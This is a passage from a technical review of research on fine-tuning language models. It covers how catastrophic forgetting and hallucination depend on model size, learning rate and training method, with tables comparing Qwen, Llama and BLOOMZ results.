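When only about 15 parameters were trained, the 7B model achieved two-thirds of the gain that full fine-tuning gives, and the 3B model less than a third. With a few hundred, the difference almost disappeared. Model family also mattered. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach similar performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

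Ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers was much less efficient than reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's score from 76 to 91 percent, while training the same number on worked answers raised it only to 83 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, nearly all of it relevant, whereas a worked answer carries far more, and the model has to fit its incidental wording along with the method. A company that trains a model on old support replies is using the less efficient method.

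If the low-dimension account is right, a small model should need a bigger adapter than a large one to learn the same narrow task. That happened in these experiments, but the disadvantage may matter little in practice. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) adapted 18 language models from 0.5B to 26B parameters by training one vector for each layer and adding it to the model's internal state, identically for every input. Averaged over 17 tasks, the models scored 62.0 percent before training, 74.6 with these vectors and 74.5 with LoRA. Each model's score with the vectors was within 1.1 points of its score with LoRA. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA trained 9.2 million numbers, while the vectors had only about 40,000. That is far more than 13 but still tiny, so even small models seem to need only a simple change for many tasks.

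Gröger and colleagues also trained ordinary LoRA adapters and replaced each adapter's effect with its average over many inputs. The averaged version kept 92 percent of the gain on rules the models could already follow, such as returning the last word of a text, and 74 percent on arbitrary rules that pretraining could not have taught, such as a made-up lookup table. Much of what LoRA learns is therefore the same shift on every input, especially when the model already knows how to do the task. That shift also affects inputs unrelated to the task, which is one way a very small adapter could change a model's behavior widely.

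### Random changes that improve a model

If good solutions are common near a model's weights, random changes should sometimes find them. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B parameters. Like Springer and colleagues, they added Gaussian noise to every weight, here with a standard deviation of 0.001. They then scored the altered model without any training. They repeated this hundreds of times for each model and calculated what they call the solution density:

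$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta + \epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big]$$

Here s is the score on a task, θ the original weights, ε the noise and m the required improvement. With m = 0, the density is the share of altered models that do at least as well as the original. From the smallest model to the largest, this share rose from 0 to 64 percent on GSM8K and from 8 to 60 percent on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target.

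If noise changed only a few borderline answers at random, about half of the altered models would match or beat the original. The 32B model's 64 percent is not far above that, while the 0.5B model's 0 percent means that noise always made it worse. Much of the trend may therefore reflect large models' tolerance of noise rather than many better models nearby. The 32B model tolerates the noise even though the same noise per weight moves it eight times as far in total as it moves the 0.5B model. Gan and Isola's better evidence for good solutions nearby is that the share of altered models that improved by larger margins, such as 5 percent, also rose with size.

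In Springer's tests, such noise made models worse at predicting general text. The two results are compatible, since a change can help with one task while making the model worse overall. Gan and Isola found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others, and that this specialisation increased with model size. A large model may have many nearby versions that are better at mathematics, but those versions can be worse at other tasks.

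Gan and Isola also turned random guessing into a training method. They made 5,000 altered copies of a model, tested each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and had them vote on each answer. This did about as well as standard reinforcement learning methods given the same training compute. The method failed on the smallest GPT-2 and helped Qwen2.5-0.5B only a little on Countdown, but became much more effective at around 1.5B. Some of the gains were superficial. Of the 3B model's improvement on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original had got wrong.

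### Similar gains without changing the weights

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains, then obtained similar ones without changing the model's weights. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest score normally comes next. For each copy of the model, the researchers drew one random number per token and added it to that token's score at every step and for every question. One copy might slightly favour "so" throughout, and another "therefore". They selected the best 50 copies and had them vote, as before.

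The next table shows percent correct on Countdown. For comparison, the last column gives the score from a vote over 50 answers drawn from the unaltered model by ordinary random sampling, with no selection.

| Model | Original | Noise in weights | Noise in output scores | Sampling and voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
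| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Adding noise to the output scores worked about as well as adding noise to the weights. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22, and each was better in three of the other six. For the 3B and 7B models on Countdown, voting alone was enough. Selection helped the weaker models, whose random answers were wrong too often for voting alone to work.

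Dufour and colleagues also found little sign that the selected copies were real specialists. For OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, the best altered copy beat the original by 11 points on the examples used to select it but by only 2.4 on new ones. In another test on new questions, selected copies scored 69.7 percent on average, random altered copies 69.4 and the original 67.7. Combining many slightly different answers produced most of the improvement to over 90 percent.

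These methods still gain more from larger models, at least on Countdown within the Qwen2.5 family. But the gains grow similarly when the weights stay fixed, so they are not evidence that better models lie nearby in weight space. Larger models may simply produce the right answer more often across varied attempts. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful solutions near the weights, and their language experiments stop at 7B. They also do not repeat the density measurements up to 32B, so the finding that individual large models tolerate noise better still stands.

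How common good solutions are also depends on the task. Gröger and colleagues tried 300 random changes per model at several noise levels and found some that improved GSM8K scores in 12 of their 18 models. They then searched for changes that produced nine other behaviors, such as answering in a given language. They found none in the quarter of cases where only a narrow range of changes to the model produced the behavior, and succeeded in 17 percent of the cases with the widest range.

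The density account implies that random search will usually fail for a small model on a narrow task, and it largely did. Fine-tuning may still succeed, because it follows gradients, which can find solutions that random search would miss. The account would matter more for forgetting if small models had to move further from their starting weights to reach a solution and forgot more as a result. None of these experiments tested that, but *RL's Razor* found that the trade-off between learning and forgetting did not change with model size, which is some evidence against it.

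### When a wider network forgets less

Another theory concerns how much training changes a network's features, the patterns in the input that its neurons respond to. In the lazy regime, features barely change and the network learns mainly by combining existing ones differently. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, training reshapes the features, which usually helps the network learn the new task but can destroy features that older abilities depend on.

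Increasing width, the number of neurons in each layer, can push a network towards the lazy regime, depending on how its designers scale the output. Suppose the output is the sum of n neurons' signals divided by √n, and it has to change by 1. If all the neurons shift equally, each shifts by 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000, so the wider network learns the same thing while disturbing each feature less. But if the designers divide the sum by n instead, each neuron has to shift by 1 regardless of width, and extra width gives no protection.

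*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of scaling in image classifiers that learned to recognise different groups of objects one after another. Wider networks forgot less under the scaling that made them lazier, but not under the one that kept feature learning constant. It then varied the amount of feature learning directly, on a scale where values near 0 are lazy and 1 is rich. Forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose steeply, and width helped only below the threshold. The best overall performance came at about 0.1 for every width, because networks that were too lazy learned the new tasks badly.

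This could explain why some studies found that wider networks forgot less, while a later one found that longer training removed the advantage. Longer training changes features more, so it can take a wide network out of the lazy regime. Extra depth also tends to increase feature learning, which fits a result cited in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), that wide networks forget less than deep ones with the same number of parameters. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) simulated the simplest case, a linear model with fixed features, and found that adding parameters steadily reduced the damage that a second task did to the first.

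One of Graldi's experiments is closer to fine-tuning a language model. When each task contained many kinds of object, the features learned on the first task were good enough for the later ones. After the first task, the network therefore behaved lazily even at settings that normally produce feature learning, and wider networks forgot less. This result, which Graldi and colleagues call the pretraining effect, suggests that larger pretrained models should forget less as long as their existing features suit the new task and training is gentle. With long or aggressive training on unfamiliar material, large and small models could both forget a lot.

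The theory therefore implies that a small model should forget more than a large one in gentle training on a familiar narrow task, though neither should forget much. The gap between the support-desk company's two candidates might be modest. Llama 3.1 8B is only twice as wide as Llama 3.2 1B, so by the √n calculation its features would shift about 30 percent less, and it is also twice as deep, which may increase the shift. Rofin and colleagues found that larger changes in language models' internal representations went with more forgetting, which gives the theory some support. But they compared models of similar size, and Graldi's experiments used only small image networks, so the predicted benefit of width in language models remains a conjecture.

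### Keeping tasks apart

Forgetting also depends on whether the old and new tasks use the same features. Suppose a layer receives features f_B from an example of the new task and makes an error e. One training step at learning rate η changes the layer's weights W, which in turn changes the layer's output for an example of the old task with features f_A:

$$\Delta W f_A = -\eta\, e\,(f_B \cdot f_A)$$

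If the two sets of features are orthogonal, their product is zero and the step has no effect on the old example. The more they overlap, the more the old output changes, though this change can be harmless if both tasks need the same adjustment. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found that image classifiers forgot most when the two tasks were moderately similar, and that most of the forgetting came from the layers closest to the output.

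In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) suggested that larger pretrained models forget less partly because their features for different classes are more orthogonal. They measured the overlap between features on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1. For one image classifier, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 after training from scratch and 0.466 with pretraining. Overlap and forgetting both fell as pretrained models grew, but neither showed a clear trend with size in models trained from scratch. Ramasesh and colleagues did not test whether changing the overlap alone would change forgetting, and the largest of these models had only 87 million parameters.

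If the same is true of language models, training a small one on support tickets should affect its other abilities more than it would in a large model. The abilities most at risk would be those that share some features with the tickets but need different answers, such as writing formal letters, rather than less related ones like arithmetic. Existing results on language models do not clearly show this pattern. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, for example, mathematics text caused the most forgetting in the smallest model, even though it looks very unlike web text. But texts that look different can still share features inside a model, so a proper test would have to measure the overlap directly, in language models of several sizes.

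## Forgetting in released models of different sizes

Some studies of released models found that larger models forget less, some found that they forget more, and some found no clear difference. Differences in learning rates probably explain part of the disagreement. Researchers have sometimes compared models at rates that were far too high, and such a rate can destroy half of a model's general ability. When researchers chose training settings to preserve old abilities, models from 1B to 14B parameters lost only a few points on most tasks, and size made little difference.

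### An early disagreement

Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks, mainly small image classifiers, on one task after another. Pretrained networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and forgetting decreased steadily as the networks and their pretraining datasets grew.

A year later, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* reported the opposite. The researchers mainly tested BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models that already followed instructions. Models of 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B and 7.1B parameters learned five writing tasks one after another, including simplifying text, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. After each task, the researchers measured what share of its original score on general tests each model had lost. From the smallest model to the largest, the average loss rose from 9.5 to 18.4 percent on knowledge, from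 6.7 to 13.6 percent on reasoning, and from 18.0 to 26.8 percent on reading comprehension.

The paper suggests that the larger models lost more because they performed better to begin with. The scores before the first task and after the last one support this. The final column, which is not in the paper, corrects the reading scores for guessing.

| Model | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Reading before | Reading after | Share of reading score above chance lost |
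|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. The 1.1B model started only two points above that, and the 7.1B model started eight points above it. All four models finished at about 25 percent. The 7.1B model lost more points because it was the only one whose starting score on this test showed much knowledge.

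The reading test also has four answer options. Correcting its scores for guessing with Harmon and colleagues' formula reverses the result, and the smallest model turns out to have lost the largest share of its ability. The same correction leaves no clear trend on the reasoning tests. Even corrected averages can hide losses that would show up when counting individual forgotten answers, as Harmon and colleagues do.

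Other differences between the models mattered more than size. LLaMA 7B lost 32 percent of its reading score, while Alpaca, the same model after training on 52,000 varied instructions, lost only 10 percent. That gap is more than twice the gap between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models. In the BLOOM family, earlier instruction training had the opposite effect. BLOOMZ 7.1B, the instruction-trained version of BLOOM 7.1B, lost 27 percent, while BLOOM 7.1B lost 12 percent.

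Later papers cite the study for opposite conclusions. Kalajdzievski read it as showing that larger models forget more. *RL's Razor* lists it, along with Ramasesh and colleagues' paper, among work suggesting that larger models forget less. The study reported the opposite, although its reading scores do suggest less forgetting in larger models after the correction for guessing.

### Translation: the best case for larger models

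The clearest recent evidence in favour of larger models is in Liu and Niehues's *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025). They fine-tuned models to translate between English and a few other languages, then tested them on language pairs missing from the training data. For example, a model trained on German–English and Czech–English might be tested on translating German into Czech.

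Larger models forgot less in both families that allowed a comparison. Qwen2.5-7B forgot much less than Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the 0.6B version of M2M-124, a model built only for translation, forgot less than the 0.2B version. Training on 54 million sentence pairs lowered the 0.2B model's quality score on new combinations of familiar languages from 60.5 to 53.0 but raised the 0.6B model's score. Both M2M models still lost a great deal of quality when translating into a language missing from the fine-tuning data.

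The amount of data also mattered. Liu and Niehues drew samples of different sizes from the large dataset. Performance on the untrained combinations barely changed with 12,000 sentences per language pair, but losses appeared at 120,000 and became severe at 1.2 million. It is encouraging that the support-desk company has only 2,000 tickets, though drafting replies is a different task from translation.

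The two Qwen models were trained at different learning rates, which may have caused some of the 0.5B model's extra forgetting. The 0.5B model was trained at 0.0005, five times the 0.0001 used to fully fine-tune the 7B model, whose training was unstable at higher rates. The M2M comparison avoids this problem because both models were trained at the same rate, but both are very small.

Llama 3 8B, tested in the same study, shows that size doesn't guarantee retention. After LoRA fine-tuning on only 117,000 sentence pairs, the share of its translations in the requested language fell from 85 to 22 percent on language pairs it hadn't been trained on. Liu and Niehues suggest that because every training example had English on one side, the model learned to associate other languages, such as German, with English.

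They then repeated the training with each instruction written in the target language instead of English. This time 82 percent of the translations were in the right language, and their quality was higher than before fine-tuning. Changing the wording of the prompts thus prevented most of the damage. The model trained on English instructions could still translate into Czech, but it had learned a misleading rule about when to do so.

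### The same trade-off from 3B to 14B

*RL's Razor* covers many fine-tuning runs on chemistry questions for each size of Qwen2.5, with different learning rates, batch sizes (the number of examples per training step) and numbers of passes through the data, so it doesn't judge every model by one recipe. It then compares the best trade-offs for each size, meaning the runs where no other run of that size did better on chemistry without doing worse on the old tests.

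At 3B, 7B and 14B alike, reaching high accuracy on chemistry meant a substantial loss elsewhere, and the trade-off had the same shape.

The paper is mainly about why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers. Its explanation is that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning shifts the model's answers to the new task's questions, as measured by KL divergence. Marek and colleagues used the same measure as a penalty on old text. In the language-model experiments, this shift accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. In a small image network, it accounted for 96 percent, while measures of how far the weights moved accounted for at most 58 percent.

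Reinforcement learning keeps the shift small because the model trains on answers it already tends to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning can also keep the shift small if the examples are chosen well. In the image network, fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

This may explain why size made no difference in the chemistry experiment. If forgetting depends on how far the training examples are from a model's own answers, a larger model forgets less only when its answers start out closer to those examples. For the support desk, the theory implies that training on replies worded roughly as the model would word them should cause less forgetting than training on replies in an unfamiliar style. *RL's Razor* does not test this prediction across model sizes.

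### From 4B to 80B

Thede and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes. They grouped seven models into small (4B), medium (8B to 14B) and large (70B and 80B). For most abilities, forgetting showed no consistent trend across the groups.

The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more. The models still formatted citations correctly but more often cited the wrong sources. Small and medium models were also more likely than large ones to have two problems that a support desk would notice: leaving out relevant information, and refusing a request because part of it was missing.

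The size groups don't contain the same model families, which makes a trend harder to see because a difference between the groups could reflect family rather than size. The small group has a Qwen and a Gemma model but no Llama, and the large group has a Qwen and a Llama but no Gemma. After ordinary fine-tuning on legal data, replies became 39 percent less wordy in the Gemma models and 36 percent in the Llama models, but only 3 percent in the Qwen models.

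The models also learned different amounts from the same training recipe. On a set of legal reasoning tasks, Llama 8B improved by 9.6 percent and Llama 70B did not improve, while Qwen 4B improved by 3.2 percent and Qwen 80B got slightly worse. The large models had less room to improve, but the learning rate chosen for all seven models may also have been too low for the large ones to learn much. In that case, comparing forgetting alone would make the large models look better than they should, because they forgot a similar amount while learning less.

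The training method had a much clearer effect than size. Thede and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers while limiting how far it departs from the original model. When they kept the amount of data, the mix of topics and the learning rate the same, average losses were about 13 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and under 3 percent with preference optimisation. A company needs pairs of better and worse replies to use this method, but old support tickets usually contain only one reply.

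### One test question or nine points of general ability

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) give the best evidence on how much forgetting depends on training settings. They fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,000 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request and filling in its inputs. The next table compares two settings, with results averaged over three seeds. The old-ability score averages six tests, three of which appear in the last columns.

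| Setting | New task | Old abilities | Following instructions | Writing code | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| Learning rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 |

With the higher rate, the model scored 1.03 points better on the new task and 9.27 points worse on old abilities. The new-task test has only 97 questions, so the gain is one question and could easily be chance. Someone who chose the rate by new-task score alone would have lost about nine points of general ability.

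With smaller batches, the gentler setting takes about 500 small steps instead of about 130 larger ones. Training longer at a low learning rate helped less than using smaller batches did. In a separate test on chemistry questions, a third pass through the data raised the score slightly, but it stayed below what higher learning rates reached in two passes.

General knowledge scores barely fell under either setting, so a company that checked only a multiple-choice knowledge test would have missed the damage. Across three new tasks, the highest learning rate lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free writing, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. The model may still have much of the knowledge but be worse at using it to write a valid answer.

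### Choosing settings that preserve old abilities

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by adding two numbers:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}}$$

The rule is to add the change in score on the new task to the change in the average score on old abilities, which is usually negative, and choose the setting with the highest total. On the chemistry questions, the setting chosen this way gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on old abilities, for a total of 33.2. The setting with the best chemistry score gained 36.8 and lost 8.5, for a total of 28.3.

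The choice of rule doesn't always matter. When Joshi and colleagues searched 21 settings for the tool-use task, the setting with the best score on the new task also had the highest total. Choosing by the highest total can hide a large loss in one area, because it averages over nine kinds of ability. After training on bar exam questions with the chosen setting, the average fell by 9.9 points, but instruction following fell by 23 and mathematics by 19.

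A company that can't accept such losses can instead set a limit and look for the largest gain within it. When losses were limited to 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on the bar exam, down from 23.3 without a limit. Self-distillation gained 18.5 points within the same limit. In this method, the model trains on its own answers with guidance from a copy of itself that is given the correct answer. So on some tasks, learning still conflicts with retention even with good settings, and the training method can matter.

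Testing nine abilities after each of 21 runs is expensive, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a cheaper procedure. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choices as all nine. The search itself can also be short:

1. Start with small batches and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
2. If old abilities fall by more than 2 points, try a lower rate. Otherwise try a higher one.
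3. When there are no more rates to try, take the run with the highest total and check whether a larger batch improves it.

This took four runs per task. It found the best setting for two of the three tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best total for the third. Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that would appear during training, such as unusually large changes in the weights, but found none, so the company would have to test old abilities directly.

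### The same tests on a 14B model

Joshi and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. High learning rates still caused severe forgetting, while gentler settings again gave similar gains with much less forgetting. The next table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning with settings chosen by the total.

| New task | 7B gain | 7B loss of old abilities | 14B gain | 14B loss of old abilities |
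|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The 14B model lost less than the 7B on all three tasks, though the difference on chemistry is negligible. It also gained less, because it started with higher scores on the new tasks. On tool use, it lost more per point gained than the 7B did. The bar exam is the best evidence that size helps, since the 14B lost about half as much there, gained nearly as much, and reached a higher final score.

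These results conflict with *RL's Razor*, which used the same chemistry questions and reported that high accuracy required substantial forgetting at every model size. The 7B model here lost only 1.4 points. The range of settings is unlikely to explain the difference, because the search in *RL's Razor* included the learning rate and batch size that Joshi and colleagues chose. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported in a later paper by some of the *RL's Razor* researchers, and they don't know why.

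### Were earlier size effects due to the learning rate?

Joshi and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, the support-desk company's two candidates. They fine-tuned each model with two settings. The first came from another team's training script and had a high learning rate. For the second, they changed only the learning rate and batch size, to improve retention. They don't compare the two sizes, but readers can do so from their figures.

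| New task | Setting | 1B: new task | 1B: old abilities | 8B: new task | 8B: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | High rate | +4.3 | −24.0 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| General knowledge | Better retention | +6.2 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Following instructions | High rate | +26.3 | −20.8 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| Following instructions | Better retention | +24.6 | −3.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 |

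The 8B model lost more points than the 1B on both tasks at the high rates, but fewer with the gentler settings. A comparison of the two could therefore suggest that larger models forget more or that they forget less, depending on the training script. As a share of the starting score, the losses at high rates were about equal: the 1B lost 55 and 45 percent on the two tasks, and the 8B lost 59 and 44 percent. With the gentler settings, the 1B lost 6 to 9 percent and the 8B at most 3 percent.

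This is some evidence that the 8B model is more robust when someone tunes both models carefully. But its advantage is only two or three points, while better settings reduced the 1B model's forgetting by 17 to 21 points. As in similar comparisons, the two Llamas also differ in pretraining, so the advantage may not come from size alone. Joshi and colleagues used full fine-tuning, so the figures may not apply to LoRA.

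The same effect could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* used a single learning rate for every size, and Riemer and colleagues chose theirs using a 3B model. Both found more forgetting in larger models. Bethune and colleagues gave their larger models lower learning rates, as Liu and Niehues did with Qwen2.5-7B, and found less forgetting in them. *RL's Razor* searched over learning rates at each size and found no difference in forgetting between sizes.

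The same learning rate could be too high for a larger model, plausibly because of how Adam, the usual training algorithm, updates weights. Each step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the model. A neuron in a layer twice as wide adds up twice as many of these changes, so its output can move up to twice as far. O'Neill and colleagues also found that too high a rate was more likely to ruin a larger model.

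But learning rates can't explain all of the difference in forgetting, because the larger of the two M2M translation models forgot less even though both were trained at the same rate. Thede and colleagues also used one rate for all their models and found no trend with size, perhaps because their rate was only a twentieth of the one in the BLOOMZ experiments. A proper test would repeat the BLOOMZ or Qwen2.5 comparisons with the learning rate tuned separately for each model size, based on what the models retain as well as what they learn.

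The table below lists the main comparisons of forgetting across sizes, including those on models that researchers pretrained themselves.

| Study | Sizes | Training | How the study compared sizes | Forgetting in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Small, mainly image models | Tasks in sequence | Same tasks | Less |
| *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* | 1.1B to 7.1B | Five tasks in sequence | Same learning rate | More, but not after correcting for guessing |
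| Riemer and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | LoRA | Same recipe, chosen on a 3B model | More |
| Bethune and colleagues | 41M to 1.27B | Full fine-tuning | Each model at its best point on the new text, lower rates for larger models | Less |
| Marek and colleagues | Mostly 46M or less | Full fine-tuning | Equal loss on the new text | Less |
| Liu and Niehues, M2M-124 | 0.2B and 0.6B | Full fine-tuning | Same learning rate | Less |
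| Liu and Niehues, Qwen2.5 | 0.5B and 7B | Full fine-tuning | Lower rate for the 7B | Much less |
| *RL's Razor* | 3B to 14B | Full fine-tuning | Best trade-offs from a search at each size | Same |
| Thede and colleagues | 4B to 80B | Mainly ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation | Same recipe for each method | No consistent trend, except more loss of citation accuracy in small models |
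| Joshi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 7B and 14B | Full fine-tuning | Settings chosen at each size for gain and retention | Same or less |
| Joshi and colleagues, Llama | 1B and 8B | Full fine-tuning | High rates from another team's script | More in points, about the same as a share |
| Joshi and colleagues, Llama | 1B and 8B | Full fine-tuning | Settings chosen for better retention | Slightly less |

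## Hallucination after fine-tuning: experiments on facts and model size

Fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't learn in pretraining makes it give more false answers, even to questions it used to get right. These errors increase gradually as the model learns the new facts, and seem to come more from interference between similar facts than from limited capacity. In one direct comparison, 7B and 8B models lost fewer facts than a 1.5B model. But larger models seem more likely to replace a rare fact with a common one, so whether size helps depends on the kind of error.

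### Known and unknown facts

A language model's knowledge of a fact is a matter of degree, because the model can answer the same question correctly after one prompt and wrongly after another. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing a different set of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the answer formed by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 more sampled at random from the model's probabilities.

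| Category | Most probable answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

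The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the dataset made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the examples, and accuracy was clearly lower for datasets with unknown examples than for the same datasets without them.

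A simple formula accounted for 86 percent of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half of the examples are known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 percent when the model has learned all of the known ones and none of the unknown ones. Learning all of the unknown ones then lowers accuracy to 36.4 percent, which cancels the gain from learning the known ones. These accuracies are low because the test includes many facts that the model never knew.

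The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the model. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. Training only on highly known facts kept accuracy on those facts above 98 percent, but gave 40.5 percent on the full test. Training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6 percent, because it helped the model with facts it knew less firmly. Someone who filters training data should therefore remove facts the model doesn't know, but keep those it only sometimes gets right.

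Support tickets contain many facts the model doesn't already know, such as the names of the company's products and its delivery times. Stopping training early would limit the harm, but the model would then learn few of those facts. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, so their experiment doesn't show how model size affects the result.

### Protecting old facts during fine-tuning

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for remedies. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other highly known facts. They defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

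Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 percent in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the format of the answers. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall when the training data contained only known facts.

One remedy is to train only some of the weights. Language models alternate between attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training each kind of layer.

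| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the training data | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because it kept the model from learning new ones. Smaller groups of weights followed the same pattern. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only one part of the feed-forward layers, for example, the model learned 24 percent of the new facts and its accuracy on held-out facts was 88 percent. They write in the paper's appendix that training all of the attention weights is not enough to prevent forgetting, but their figures for the 1.5B model contradict this.

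Attention-only training would suit a company that wants a certain tone and format and can supply facts another way, such as by adding the relevant policy to each prompt. If the model has to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and then train on all the facts with a penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from the copy's. Marek and colleagues also used this penalty, the KL divergence, but here it is computed on the new training examples, so the method needs no replay text.

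With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts. The penalty seems to work by preserving the copy's ranking of plausible answers. In a related experiment, applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

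Methods that limit changes to the weights were much less effective than self-distillation. Accuracy on held-out facts was 83.4 percent after fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 64, compared with 90.8 percent after self-distillation and 78.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore not a reliable way to prevent this kind of error.

A dataset in which half the examples are unknown facts is an extreme case. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-out facts was 82.0 percent before training and 79.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2 with self-distillation and 86.0 with attention-only training. The drop after ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller than in the main experiment, and with only 229 test questions, these differences are uncertain. But a judge model chose the attention-only model's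 answers over the reference answers only 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 52 for self-distillation.

### Interference or lack of room?

New facts could displace old ones because the model has little spare capacity, as in the tiny models that Marek and colleagues studied. Learning a new fact could instead disturb only the old facts that the model represents in a similar way. Or training on new facts could teach the model to answer questions whether or not it has learned the answers.

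To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5B model which countries many invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model lacked capacity, or were just learning to answer whether or not it knew the answer, a given number of facts should do similar damage with either kind of name.

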